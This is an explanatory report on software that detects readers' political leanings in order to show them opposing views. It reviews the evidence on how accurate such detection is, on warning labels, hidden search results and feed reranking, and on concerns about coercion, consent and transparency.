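# Software that counters a reader's views: coercion, consent, transparency and unequal effects

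## What is a bias-aware system, and what worries people about it?

A bias-aware system is software that detects its users' cognitive biases and takes them into account. One kind infers which way a reader leans on a question and then changes the page to show her the other side more often. A news site, search engine, social feed, browser extension or chatbot could work like this.

Suppose a woman who reads about immigration on a news site thinks her country should admit more people. In one month she opens forty articles on the subject, and thirty-four of them argue for her view. The site's software logs this and flags her as avoiding the other side. The next morning, the site puts an article arguing for lower immigration at the top of her page. She did not ask for it, and depending on how the engineers designed the software, she may never find out why it is there.

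A cognitive bias, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term in the 1970s, is a systematic departure from rational judgement. The most relevant one here is confirmation bias, which Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, defined as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". Psychologists often include remembering evidence in such ways. Confirmation bias is one possible cause of selective exposure, the behaviour of choosing information that agrees with one's views and avoiding information that does not. *Bias-Aware Systems* (Boonprakong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) names cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of facts that clash with one's beliefs, as another.

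The difference between behaviour and bias matters because software can log only behaviour. If 34 of the 40 articles she read argue her way, that is no sign of bias when 85 percent of the site's immigration coverage does the same. Researchers face a similar problem. *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*, a study of which texts about migration people choose to read, notes that its set-up may exaggerate selective exposure, since participants had to choose between texts for and against and could not read about something else.

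Opposing content is material that argues against a particular reader's position. An article on lower immigration may oppose one reader's view and support her neighbour's, so a site can't label it as opposing without knowing who is reading.

### The loop

The usual reason for wanting such a system is a feedback loop between readers and recommenders, the programs that choose and order what a site shows. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines the loop as one in which people's choices supply the data that train the recommender, and its output influences their next choices. When the immigration reader clicks on a sympathetic piece about refugees, the recommender, which its owners have tuned to keep her clicking, ranks similar pieces higher. She now picks from a list that leans further her way, so her next clicks lean further too, and the recommender trains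 on those. This can happen without anyone intending it. Boonprakong and colleagues describe the reader's bias and the recommender's tuning as reinforcing each other.

Barlacchi and colleagues simulated the loop using real purchase histories from Amazon and listening histories from Last.fm. Each time a simulated user picks an item, she takes it from the recommended list with probability η and otherwise chooses for herself from items she is aware of. The recommender retrains at regular intervals. When the researchers held η fixed, the variety in what each person consumed fell over time under every recommender they tried. Runs with a higher η could still end with more variety per person than runs with a lower one. This may explain why earlier studies contradicted each other, since a comparison at a single point in time can show recommenders broadening people's tastes even while those tastes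 are narrowing over time.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) is closer to news than the shopping example is, because its mathematical model gives every recommended item a stance between 0 and 1. Each user's opinion shifts in response to what she sees. In the model, two groups that start only slightly apart drift until the population settles into a polarized state. Occasionally recommending something that differs from the user's current opinion weakens this feedback loop, but the platform has to balance the added diversity against engagement. This is the simplest form of the bias-aware idea, and the tradeoff helps explain why a commercial site might hesitate to adopt it.

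The loop is a clear and plausible mechanism, but the evidence that it polarizes readers is weak. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and gave some viewers more partisan recommendations. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they found no detectable polarizing effect on attitudes. The exposure was short, so the experiments could have missed a drift over years. Barlacchi and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on news and social media, found mixed results. Anyone who wants to override a reader's choices to break the loop has to account for how weak this evidence is.

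### Three steps, and where the idea came from

A bias-aware system of this kind has to do three things:

1. Infer the reader's leaning, from clicks, reading time or, in laboratories, eye trackers and brain sensors.
2. Decide that the leaning needs countering.
3. Change the page. Any such change is an intervention.

Descriptions of bias-aware systems tend to say little about how to decide when a reader is biased. A framework that Alexander Nussbaumer and colleagues published in 2016, on which Boonprakong and colleagues draw, collects data on how people use a program, learns to detect biases from the data, and gives the users feedback. But detecting that a woman reads mostly one side doesn't show that anything is wrong, since she may have considered the other side years ago and rejected it. Someone at the site has to choose a threshold, such as reading one side thirty-four times out of forty,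 or thirty-nine, and that choice reflects an opinion about how people ought to read.

Psychologists disagree about how much of this is error. Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that mental shortcuts are often a fast and rational way to decide. Boonprakong's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying and Understanding the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Human-Computer Interaction* (2025), treats biases as built-in features of the mind that help in some settings and do harm in others. It also cites a survey of 112 papers on data visualisation, in which only three took a balanced view of cognitive biases and none took a positive one. Engineers who learn about bias from such papers will probably set the threshold low.

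One of the two origins of bias-aware systems is a line of computing research with no political purpose. Since the late 1990s, engineers had built "context-aware" software, which adapts to circumstances such as the user's location. Bulling and Zander (2014), in *Cognition-Aware Computing*, argued that this work left out much of what goes on inside the user, and proposed inferring mental state from eye movements and brain activity. Dingler (2016), in *Cognition-aware systems to support information intake and learning*, applied this idea to reading and study, noting that concentration rises and falls through the day and that most applications do not adjust to it.

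The idea of bias-aware systems also comes from the worry about filter bubbles, a phrase that the activist Eli Pariser made famous with a 2011 book about personalised feeds that close people off from views unlike their own. In 2023, Boonprakong, Dingler and colleagues connected this worry with work on cognition-aware systems. They showed people statements for and against their views on subjects such as climate change and feminism while recording gaze, sweat and blood oxygen in the brain. They described bias-aware systems as similar to cognition-aware ones but focused on biases and predispositions, and hoped that such systems would help people out of their filter bubbles. Their best classifier barely beat guessing, and they acknowledged that much work remained.

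Software that detects that a reader is tired can save a long article for the morning. Responding to her bias instead is a bigger change than it sounds, because the software has to judge which article she should read.

### Bias in the reader, bias in the software

"Bias-aware" can refer to bias in people or in software. *How Do HCI Researchers Study Cognitive Biases?* (Boonprakong, Tag and colleagues, 2025), a review of 127 papers on human-computer interaction (HCI), distinguishes cognitive bias, which occurs in people's judgement, from algorithmic bias, systematic errors in software that produce unfair outcomes. Machine-learning engineers often use "bias-aware" for a program that corrects algorithmic bias, such as a hiring tool adjusted so that it stops marking women down. This report uses the term for software that addresses biases in the reader, as does *CommSense* (2026), a tool for navigating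 online comments.

A bias-aware system, which tries to detect bias in its readers, can itself be badly biased. Most participants in the 2023 experiments leaned left because the researchers recruited largely from a university community. A detector trained on people like that might be less accurate for conservatives, and the system would then try to correct their reading of the news based on wrong judgments about their bias.

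### The three worries

*Escaping the Filter Bubble* (Krämer, Hienert and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical chatbot that would detect selective exposure as it happens and offer alternative views. The team built a search engine over some 86,000 German news articles, asked participants to imagine catching up on the immigration debate while waiting for a late train, and looked for signs of selective exposure in their brain waves. They ended up with usable data from five people. The paper also gives the most compact statement of what could go wrong, in four sentences on ethics near the end of its discussion.

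The first worry is coercion. They write that imposing diverse viewpoints on users without their consent "might lead to perceived coercion", which would undermine trust in the system. But a reader's feeling of coercion may not match what the site does. The immigration reader might feel forced by an article she is free to ignore, and she won't feel forced by a site that steers her without her noticing, even if its conduct is objectionable. The only source they cite here is a 2004 article by John Lee and Katrina See on trust in automation, a subject far removed from news feeds that counter readers' views.

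The next concern is transparency, the demand that designers make clear "how and why content is adapted". A site would have to tell a reader that it moved an article up, and that it did so because it keeps a record of her politics and has found her reading one-sided. Some of the philosophers and psychologists whom Boonprakong cites in his thesis suspect that this sort of steering works best when people don't know about it. If they are right, transparency would make the system less effective.

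The last worry is about unequal effects. Krämer and colleagues warn that algorithmic interventions may introduce their own biases, which could "disproportionately affect users with specific cognitive or ideological profiles". They do not name the profiles. The wording suggests they mean bias in the software, with a detector that misreads some groups more than others. But effects could differ even if the detector never made a mistake, because people differ in bias susceptibility, or how strongly they show a bias in a given situation. In Boonprakong's research, the strength of confirmation bias depended partly on how inclined a person was towards effortful thinking and how interested they were in the topic.

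Krämer and colleagues assert all this without testing it. Their experiment tested whether brain waves track agreement with a sentence. Nobody in it received an intervention, so nobody could have felt coerced by one. This isn't a fault in a small exploratory study, but it means the worries are still hypotheses. In the 2025 review, Boonprakong and colleagues also warn that steering people without their awareness or consent can harm their autonomy, and suggest that interfaces that exploit biases could ask for informed consent.

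The 2023 paper raises a danger that Krämer and colleagues leave out, which is that a system that detects a reader's leaning in order to counter it can also be used to reinforce it. The paper points to Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used social media data to target voters. A campaign could infer readers' leanings in the same way but change the page to support those leanings.

### Five designs

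How serious these worries are depends on what the system does to the page. Five designs cover most of the range, and each can be tried on the same reader.

1. The switch. The site offers a setting that adds opposing articles to her feed. It stays off until she turns it on, and she can turn it off again.
2. The visible label. The site puts the article on lower immigration into her feed without asking, under a line such as "Added because most of what you have read on this subject argues the other way". She can scroll past.
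3. Silent reranking. Articles for lower immigration move up her list and articles for higher immigration move down. Every article is still there, and nothing on the page tells her that the order has changed.
4. Silent rewording. A language model rewrites the articles she agrees with before they reach her, so that "a heartless crackdown on desperate families" becomes "tighter border checks". She takes the new words for the journalist's own.
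5. The gate. When she clicks on an article that argues her way, the site blocks it until she has opened one that argues against her.

Most of the technology for silent rewording already exists. *Vigil* (Kang, Noels and De Bie, 2026) describes a working browser extension that scans posts and news pages for loaded language, appeals to authority and other phrasing that plays on readers' biases, and has a language model reword it. Vigil does this openly. It underlines the phrase, explains the problem, marks the new text and offers a button that restores the original. The reader can also choose an automatic mode, which hides each post while the model works on it, so she sees the original only if she asks for it. Also unlike silent rewording, Vigil looks for the trigger in the text and has no information about the reader's opinions, so the immigration reader and her neighbour would get the same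 underlining on the same post.

The five designs also have to infer which side she is on, and each will go wrong if that inference is wrong. If she reads the case for lower immigration every Sunday in a printed newspaper, the site's log won't show it, and the gate will hold back her article until she has opened an argument she already knows well.

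## How does such a system detect a reader's leaning, and how often is it wrong?

Every news site already records what its readers click, which is the easiest evidence of their politics to collect. But a click only shows a preference if the site knows what else the reader could have clicked, and often it doesn't. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of news recommendations, compared readers' clicks with the lists of articles that the recommender had logged for them. Of the 11,440 clicks readers made on days with a logged list, only 11.29 percent were on an article from the list. A looser comparison, which included all 17,232 clicks and counted any article recommended over six months, raised the share to 14.37 percent. Readers evidently found most of their articles some other way. If the immigration reader's site is similar, its software can compare what she chose with what it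 had offered her that day for about one click in nine.

Reading time seems more revealing than clicks, since a reader can click on an article and leave after two seconds. But researchers disagree about whether longer reading suggests agreement or disagreement. Boonprakong and colleagues cite a study by Marquart in which people spent longer on news that fitted their views, one by Taber and Lodge in which they spent longer on opposing arguments, and one by Sülflow and colleagues that found no significant difference. This may be partly because Marquart let people move freely around a screen, while Taber and Lodge showed them one text at a time. Perhaps people skip an unwelcome article when they can and spend longer on it when they can't. If so, the same reading time might suggest agreement on a site's front page, but disagreement when readers have to get through an article before continuing.

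Watching may be an even weaker signal. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) created 25 fake TikTok accounts and trained them on left-leaning or right-leaning channels. Passively watching partisan videos was not enough to make the accounts' recommendations meaningfully political. An outsider can't tell whether TikTok's software failed to infer the leaning or inferred it but didn't use it to recommend videos.

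### The 2023 sensor experiments

Some researchers have tried to avoid these problems by measuring the body. An eye tracker records fixations, when the eyes rest on one point, and saccades, the jumps between them. A wristband measures skin conductance, which rises with sweat and so with arousal. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light into the forehead and uses the light that returns to estimate blood oxygen, which rises when the part of the brain behind the forehead works harder. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical rhythms through electrodes on the scalp.

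Boonprakong and colleagues used all of these except EEG in the two experiments they published in 2023. In the first, 33 people looked at 32 short texts and 32 images on four political topics. They spent longer on the items they disagreed with. The items followed each other without a pause, and blood oxygen peaks three to five seconds after a stimulus, so a reaction recorded during one item could have been caused by the previous one.

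The second experiment fixed this. Thirty-one people read 62 statements on eight topics, including abortion, renewable energy and vegetarianism. After each statement they answered three questions about it, then closed their eyes and counted to fifteen.

The researchers also needed a way to say which statements a given person agreed with. Before the reading began, each participant rated her own position on each topic from 0 (fully on the "con" side) to 100 (fully on the "pro" side). The researchers then scored every pairing of a participant *p* with a statement *s*:

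Congruence(*p*, *s*) = (Stance(*p*) − 50) × Pos(*s*)

Stance(*p*) is the participant's rating, and Pos(*s*) is +1 for a pro statement and −1 for a con statement. Someone who rates herself 80 on legal abortion and reads an anti-abortion statement gets a score of (80 − 50) × (−1) = −30. The researchers counted scores above +20 as agreeing and scores below −20 as dissenting, and discarded the scores in between.

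Participants spent an average of 12.92 seconds on each dissenting statement and 12.35 seconds on each agreeing one. The difference of about half a second is statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation of reading times, which was more than seven seconds. If the times followed bell curves, a detector that used reading time alone would be right about 51.5 percent of the time.

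The other signals did no better. Once the researchers divided the number of eye movements by the time spent reading, the difference between agreeing and dissenting statements disappeared. Skin conductance was slightly higher for dissenting statements in the first ten seconds, but not significantly so. Blood oxygen showed no difference overall. It was higher for dissenting statements among people with little interest in the topic, which Boonprakong and colleagues treat as a promising lead. I would be wary of it if only because

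 the group was only 17 people, and the researchers had tested several signals in nine combinations of timing and window length. With that many tests, a few results that just pass the usual threshold will turn up by luck.

Finally, they trained four kinds of classifier on the sensor data to tell agreeing statements from dissenting ones. The best was right 55.27 percent of the time, against 50.04 percent for always guessing the more common kind. Even this small gain may be overstated. The data set had 4,960 samples, but 31 people reading 62 statements makes only 1,922 readings, so many readings must have supplied more than one sample. The paper describes splitting the data for training and testing but does not mention keeping each person's samples together. If the researchers put samples from the same person in both sets, the classifier was tested on people whose data it had trained on, and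 it would probably be less accurate for someone new.

The participants' mostly left-leaning views cause another problem. On climate change, 28 of the 31 held the pro position and one held the con position. On multiculturalism, nobody held the con position. On these two topics, the dissenting texts were therefore almost always the con texts, and if those were harder to follow or more irritating, the sensors could have detected that instead of disagreement. On vegetarianism, twelve people held each position. Results for that topic alone would have helped separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't give them.

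Even a perfect version of this classifier would only separate text a person agrees with from text she doesn't. It wouldn't show whether she is biased, because people can treat an argument fairly even when they disagree with it.

### The brain-wave study

Krämer and colleagues recruited eight people for their EEG study but analysed data from only five, after losing one person's brain data and two people's gaze data. Each participant searched the news for eight minutes. The researchers then showed each one the 19 sentences they had looked at longest and asked how closely each sentence matched their own opinion. This produced 33 sentences with high agreement and 19 with low agreement.

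The researchers then compared theta power, the strength of brain rhythms at 5 to 8 cycles per second, which earlier studies had linked to memory. Between 1 and 1.5 seconds after the eyes landed on a word, theta power towards the back of the head was 0.72 standard deviations higher for sentences participants agreed with. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.32 to 1.73, so the data are compatible with no difference or a small one in the opposite direction.

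Krämer and colleagues call this moderate evidence. They report a posterior probability of 0.89 and an "evidence ratio" of 7.8, which they say means the data are about 7.8 times more likely under the alternative hypothesis than under the null. The numbers don't justify concluding that a difference is 7.8 times better supported than no difference, though most readers will interpret the explanation that way.

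brms' *Non-Linear Hypothesis Testing*, the manual page for a statistics package that prints results under the same two names, says that for a one-sided hypothesis the evidence ratio is the probability that the difference is positive divided by the probability that it is negative. The paper's own figures fit this. Dividing 0.89 by 0.11 gives 8.1, and rounding accounts for the gap between that and 7.8. *13.6 Testing hypotheses*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, says that this ratio is the posterior odds and in general not a Bayes factor, the quantity that Krämer and colleagues' wording describes. The two are equal if the analysis began by treating both directions as equally likely, but the comparison is still between a positive difference and a negative one. The hypothesis that theta power has nothing to do with agreement never enters into it.

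The study found odds of about eight to one that theta power rises with agreement, based on five people. That is a reasonable basis for a bigger study, and Krämer, Chiossi and Kosch (2025) proposed one in *Evaluating Eye Tracking and Electroencephalography as Indicator for Selective Exposure*, with 40 to 60 participants of diverse political views. They also wanted to find out whether eye tracking could work without EEG, which is much more sensitive to noise. They do not appear to have published results as of December 2026. *Topic Matters* (Krämer, Kern and colleagues, 2026), by members of the group, covers how the linguistic properties of a text can shape reading behaviour in selective exposure studies. The con texts raise the same difficulty for the 2023 experiments.

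### What a weak detector would flag

A detector that is right 55 percent of the time may be only slightly better than chance at picking out biased readings. Suppose that 30 percent of readings are biased, and that the detector is right 55 percent of the time whether a reading is biased or not. Out of 1,000 readings, it correctly flags 165 of the 300 biased ones and wrongly flags 315 of the other 700. About 34 in 100 of its flags are therefore correct, compared with 30 in 100 if it flagged readings at random. It also misses 135 of the biased readings.

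Even with a much better detector, one that was 80 percent accurate, a site that acted on every flag would be wrong about 37 times in 100. This assumes that 30 percent of readings are biased, which is a made-up figure because nobody knows the true one. If the true figure is lower, a larger share of the flags would be wrong. The 55 percent accuracy figure is also generous, because it comes from the easier task of telling agreement from disagreement.

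Sites can improve on this by pooling many measurements of the same reader. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 41 measurements, each with a 55 percent chance of being right, would correctly identify a fixed trait, such as which side the reader is on, about 74 percent of the time. But the errors probably aren't independent. A reader who slows down for difficult prose will do so every time, so if one side's articles are harder to read, more data will only lead the software to assign a higher probability to the wrong answer.

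### Posts, searches and chats

A system used on a news site would have to infer readers' leanings from what they click, search for and write, because the site can't attach electrodes to them. Language models have made writing much easier to use for this purpose, because they can guess a person's politics from it without special training.

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to guess whether Americans were Republicans or Democrats from what they had written online. They tested it on 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party and 1,992 Reddit users whose party the researchers inferred from their well-received comments in a conservative forum or a Democratic one. They removed the comments in those two forums from the text they gave GPT-4o.

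The researchers report F1 scores, which combine how often a classifier's guesses are right with how many members of each group it finds. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing between two equal groups gets about 0.5. From a single text, GPT-4o scored 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit. The researchers then took all of a person's texts, kept the guesses the model rated most confident, and took the majority. This raised the scores to 0.69 and 0.80 using only texts on subjects other than politics, and to 0.75 and 0.83 using only political texts. Religion was almost as revealing as politics on Debate.org, while sports and fashion revealed less. The model was more confident when a text contained words like "Tesla" or "Taylor Swift". Five human annotators who read samples of the Reddit comments were right 85 percent of the time on average.

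These scores probably overstate how well the method would work on ordinary readers. Everyone in the sample had either declared a party or won approval in a partisan forum, and people who care less about politics should be harder to classify. But GPT-4o is old, and newer models may do better.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used a less partisan sample. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 212 people in India, along with their Google and YouTube records, and had a language model guess whether each had voted for the ruling party, the main opposition or another party in the 2024 general election. ChatGPT histories gave the best result, with an F1 score of 0.52, followed by Google searches at 0.46 and YouTube searches at 0.43. Lists of watched videos came last, at 0.29, which fits with the TikTok audit. Voting was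 among the hardest things to infer. The same model scored 0.88 on gender from the same chats, though it relied partly on stereotypes and misread some groups far more than others.

| Signal | What the software had to guess | Score | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye, skin and forehead sensors (Boonprakong and colleagues) | Whether a statement agrees with the reader | 55% accuracy | 50% |
| One text (Lee and colleagues) | Republican or Democrat | F1 of 0.62 to 0.65 | 0.50 |
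| A person's non-political texts (Lee and colleagues) | Republican or Democrat | F1 of 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.50 |
| A person's political texts (Lee and colleagues) | Republican or Democrat | F1 of 0.75 to 0.83 | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT history (Zaman and Garimella) | Vote, from three options | F1 of 0.52 | Depends on how the group voted |
| YouTube watch history (Zaman and Garimella) | Vote, from three options | F1 of 0.29 | Depends on how the group voted |

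The rows measure different things, so they can be compared only roughly. The sensors classified one reading at a time, while the language models could draw on months or years of a person's writing. Still, text is clearly the better choice for a bias-aware system, because it reveals more about a reader's politics than laboratory sensors do and a site may already have it.

Chatbots have the most information from which to infer a reader's leaning, and at least one already adapts its answers to what it infers. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT remarks by invented people through its memory and custom-instruction features, without stating those people's politics. ChatGPT's answers then aligned with the views the remarks implied. A bias-aware chatbot would make the same inference and use it to argue against the reader's views.

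A reader's party is an imperfect guide to her view on immigration, since plenty of people disagree with their party on it. The software also has to classify the article. Suppose it identifies the reader's side correctly 80 percent of the time and the article's side correctly 90 percent of the time. It will then be right about whether the article opposes her view 74 percent of the time, including the cases where two mistakes cancel out. In the other 26 percent, it might send her another article she agrees with, labeled as an opposing view.

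A system can instead ask readers for their views. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), participants filled in a questionnaire about their position on each of 11 political topics and how interested they were in it. A recommender then used both answers to score articles. People can misreport their views, but asking avoids most of the guesswork described above.

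### Why a leaning is not a bias

Knowing a reader's opinions, whether by asking her or by inferring them perfectly, wouldn't tell the site whether she is biased. Designers have blurred the difference between opinion and bias for years. *CobWeb* (Das, Mehta and Lease, 2019) describes a fact-checking tool that estimated "user bias" from how reputable a person considered various news sources. When she raised her rating of a source, the tool moved her bias score by the size of the change multiplied by the source's political slant. So a person who trusted conservative outlets more got a more conservative score, whether or not she had good reasons for trusting them. The tool displayed the score as "overall political leaning" because "bias" has a negative connotation, and this label was also more accurate.

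Software can also mistake interest in a topic for a leaning. A woman who works with refugees might open thirty-four sympathetic articles because they are about refugees, rather than because they are sympathetic. *How affect shapes online information seeking about political actors* (Puschmann, Rauxloh and colleagues, 2025) combined survey answers with the browsing records of 1,863 Germans, and its results suggest that both sympathy and antipathy towards politicians influence what people search for. Software that treats every search for a politician as a sign of support would therefore count some of that politician's critics as supporters.

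Prior knowledge may be the hardest case. Boonprakong and colleagues draw on a model by the psychologist Tobias Richter, in which people first check a claim against their existing beliefs, and those with relevant knowledge can then weigh it more carefully. But knowledge can also make someone quicker to dismiss a claim. An immigration lawyer who recognises a misquoted statistic might close an article after ten seconds. A reader who can't stand the article's conclusion might do the same, and the site's log would record the two visits identically.

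To tell them apart, a site would have to find out whether each reader applies the same standard to both sides. It could show her two equally good articles that reach opposite conclusions and ask her to judge the evidence in each. Somebody would first have to decide that the articles were equally good, which is hard on a subject like immigration without taking a side. In their 2023 experiments, Boonprakong and colleagues didn't even have a measure of how strongly each statement leaned, and some participants said afterwards that certain statements didn't seem to take a side at all.

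## What does it change on the page, and does that change what people read or believe?

A site that puts an article arguing for lower immigration at the top of the immigration reader's page has changed what it shows her, but she may not read the article, or may read it without changing her opinion. In an experiment, researchers know exactly what they showed people, but they usually have to estimate reading from clicks, time or eye movements, and they have to ask people what they believe. A big effect on what people are shown often comes with a small effect on what they read and no detectable effect on what they believe.

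A site can intervene in roughly six ways, listed here from the one that changes her page least to the one that changes it most:

1. Labels. The site leaves every item where it was and adds a line of text. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) tests stance labels, which tell readers which side a search result takes. A warning label tells the reader that a result may reinforce what she already thinks.
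2. Added items. The site inserts opposing articles among the ones it would have shown anyway.
3. Reranking. Software gives each item a score and sorts the list by it. Nothing disappears, but an article in 45th place might as well have done for a reader who stops at the tenth.
4. Hiding. The site covers an agreeable item with a warning and a button. She can still read the item, at the cost of an extra click.
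5. Rewording. A language model replaces some of the author's words with its own.
6. Simulated debate. A language model plays several speakers who argue with each other, and she reads their exchange instead of a list of articles.

This isn't a ranking of how objectionable they are, since a reader might enjoy a simulated debate she started herself but resent a secret change to the order of her feed.

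### Choosing the other side

A site has to decide what a good mix of articles looks like before it can add or promote any. Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam, argued in 2019 that the answer depends on which theory of democracy the designers hold, and she described four. On a liberal view, citizens decide for themselves what they need, so the software should help the immigration reader find what she is looking for and offer opposing articles if she wants them. On a participatory view, people have to know the main positions in their society to play a part in it, so her page should represent those positions fairly. On a deliberative view, the page should present arguments from different sides on equal terms and in a reasonable tone. On a critical view, it should give extra room to people whom the mainstream media tend to leave out.

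These targets can conflict. If 70 percent of the country wants lower immigration, a participatory designer might give that position most of the space, while a deliberative designer would give it half. A critical designer might fill the page with articles by migrants, most of whom would probably already agree with the reader. Choosing content because it opposes the reader's views therefore favors some of these theories over others, usually without anyone saying so.

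The site also has to decide how far from the reader's own view to go. In the 1960s the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland proposed that people have a range of positions they find tolerable and tend to reject anything outside it. If they were right, this reader is more likely to accept an article arguing for a slower rise in immigration than one arguing for closed borders. *Responsible Opinion Formation on Debated Topics in Web Search* (Rieger, Draws and colleagues, 2024), a review of the research, warns that showing strongly opinionated people only opposing views can entrench them further. Christopher Bail and colleagues also found this effect among Republicans on Twitter. The review concludes that the best amount of diversity may lie between the minimum and the maximum, and may vary with the topic and the reader.

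Software can also change the messenger. People may listen to an unwelcome claim if it comes from someone they normally agree with. The economist Edward Glaeser and the law professor Cass Sunstein call such a person a surprising validator. One algorithm tested in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) works partly this way. It compares a reader's survey answers on nine issues with the position of each post and the average position of the account that posted it. It then looks for posts she moderately disagrees with from accounts she mostly agrees with, and for the reverse. The immigration reader might get a refugee charity's argument for admitting fewer people until there is housing for them.

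A balanced page can mislead readers on questions of fact. If a site gives equal space to climate scientists and to people who deny climate change, readers may conclude that the science is still open. Rieger and colleagues note that equal space may be worse than weighting each side by its evidence. But many political questions mix facts with values. Articles on immigration often discuss both whether it lowers wages, which is a question for economists, and whether the country should admit more people, which depends on what one cares about. A system that classifies articles only as for or against can't weigh the factual claims in an article by evidence while giving equal treatment to the views on values.

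The experiments themselves have this problem. One of the four topics in the best-known search studies was "Is Drinking Milk Healthy for Humans?", and the page always showed six results on each side. Someone who had formed a strong, well-founded opinion from the evidence would have received a warning about confirmation bias when trying to click on results that agreed with it.

### Hiding search results, or only labelling them

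Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2021), in *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion*, recruited people online who had a strong opinion on milk, homework, vegetarianism or school uniforms. Participants imagined that a discussion with a friend or relative had made them curious about the topic, then explored a page of twelve search results. For one group, warnings about confirmation bias covered the four results that agreed most strongly with the participant's opinion. Each warning advised choosing another item and included a button that said the participant was aware of the risk and wanted to see the result. A second group got the same warnings on four results chosen at random, and a third group saw the page without warnings.

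On the ordinary page, an average of 58 percent of a participant's clicks went to results that agreed with her. Hiding the four results that agreed with her cut this to 34 percent, a large effect for such a simple change. Hiding four random results reduced it only to 54 percent.

The random group helps explain why the clicks changed. Hidden results made up a third of the page but received only about a tenth of the clicks, whether the hidden results were agreeable or random. Participants in the random group couldn't tell that a warning was misplaced unless they pressed the button, and few did.

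Some arithmetic suggests that participants in the first group mostly skipped the hidden results. Their page had eight visible results, of which six opposed their views and two mildly agreed. If they gave a tenth of their clicks to the hidden results and chose among the other eight with the same slight preference for agreement that people showed on the ordinary page, agreeable results would get about 38 percent of the clicks. The actual figure was 34 percent, and the difference is small enough to be chance. So hiding results could account for nearly all of the effect even if no participant thought about her own bias.

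The participants also marked results that they would forward to a relative who wanted to form an opinion. Some did this as a separate task, on a page that kept the warnings but uncovered the results. There, 21 percent of their choices were previously hidden results, compared with 12 percent when the covers stayed on. This also suggests that much of the effect came from the covers rather than the warnings. Rieger (2022), in *Interactive Interventions to Mitigate Cognitive Bias*, came to a similar view of her own experiment. She thought people had probably ignored the hidden results because they took more effort to reach, which would mean the design had harmed their autonomy.

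Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024) ran a follow-up with 307 new people to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of covering the result. They added groups whose pages showed the warning but left the result visible, and reported the study in *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics: Support vs. Manipulation*.

| What the page did | Average share of clicks on agreeing results |
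|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| Put a warning on agreeing results | 41% |
| Put a warning on agreeing results and hid them | 34% |
| Put a warning on random results and hid them | 56% |

The researchers conclude, on thin evidence, that a warning without a cover encourages people to choose for themselves to click on fewer agreeable results. If they are right, software could counter bias without steering people, since a label leaves readers with all the information they had before. The researchers report a significance test for hiding results, but only the averages for the label alone. Those averages and their standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.02 for the fall from 53 to 41 percent, which misses the threshold of 0.005 the researchers had set because they were testing ten hypotheses.

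The researchers' argument that people were reflecting depends on another comparison. If readers were judging the results for themselves, a visible warning should put them off an agreeable result but not a random one, whereas a cover should put them off both. The averages show this pattern, but the test for it also gave a p-value of 0.02, which missed the threshold. The label probably has some effect, but a larger study would be needed to show that it makes people think.

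There is stronger evidence that the cover doesn't make people think. Of the participants whose pages hid results, 56 percent never uncovered any. Some may have skipped the box without reading it, and others may have read the warning and followed it. Either way, they rejected results they had never seen, because of the warning or because the results were harder to reach.

Rieger and colleagues also asked people for their opinion before and after the search, and found no evidence that any version of the page affected how much their opinions changed. On average, participants moved 0.84 points towards the other side on a seven-point scale. Those who clicked on nothing moved 1.01 points, so reading the pages behind the results does not seem to explain the shift. They may have learned something from the titles and snippets. Another possible explanation is that the researchers had recruited only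 people near the ends of the scale, who had little room to become more extreme, so any randomness in their second answers would look like moderation.

The result fits other work by the same group. Rieger, Kulane and Gadiraju found that attitude change in web search depended on how strong people's attitudes were at the start and on their level of confirmation bias, but not on what the search system showed them.

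Sometimes there may be no bias to correct. In a different experiment in Rieger's 2022 paper, people read eighteen contributions to a debate about topics such as school uniforms, and some of the pages offered a summary to help them remember the arguments against their own view. Participants remembered those arguments well on every version of the page. Rieger suggests that this was because the contributions were good, the page had no distractions, and people took the task seriously. If she is right, a news site could get some of the benefit of a bias-aware system, without knowing anyone's politics, by commissioning better articles and removing the clutter around them.

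### Adding and reordering posts

The search studies lasted a few minutes, with people doing a paid task. Stray and colleagues, who published their results in March 2026, changed people's real social media feeds for months. Their participants were 9,386 American adults who agreed to install a browser extension and kept it for at least a week. When a participant opened Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer, the extension intercepted the first few dozen posts and sent their text to the researchers' server. The server reordered, removed or added posts and returned the new feed within about half a second. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five algorithms or to an unaltered feed, without telling them which. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a presidential election.

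The main political outcome was affective polarization, the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other. The researchers measured it with a 100-point warmth scale and questions about having friends from each party.

| Algorithm | What it did to the feed | Used the reader's own views? | Effect on polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics | No | −0.044 |
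| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as a Democrat rejecting reparations | For some posts | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | No | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No | Not significant |
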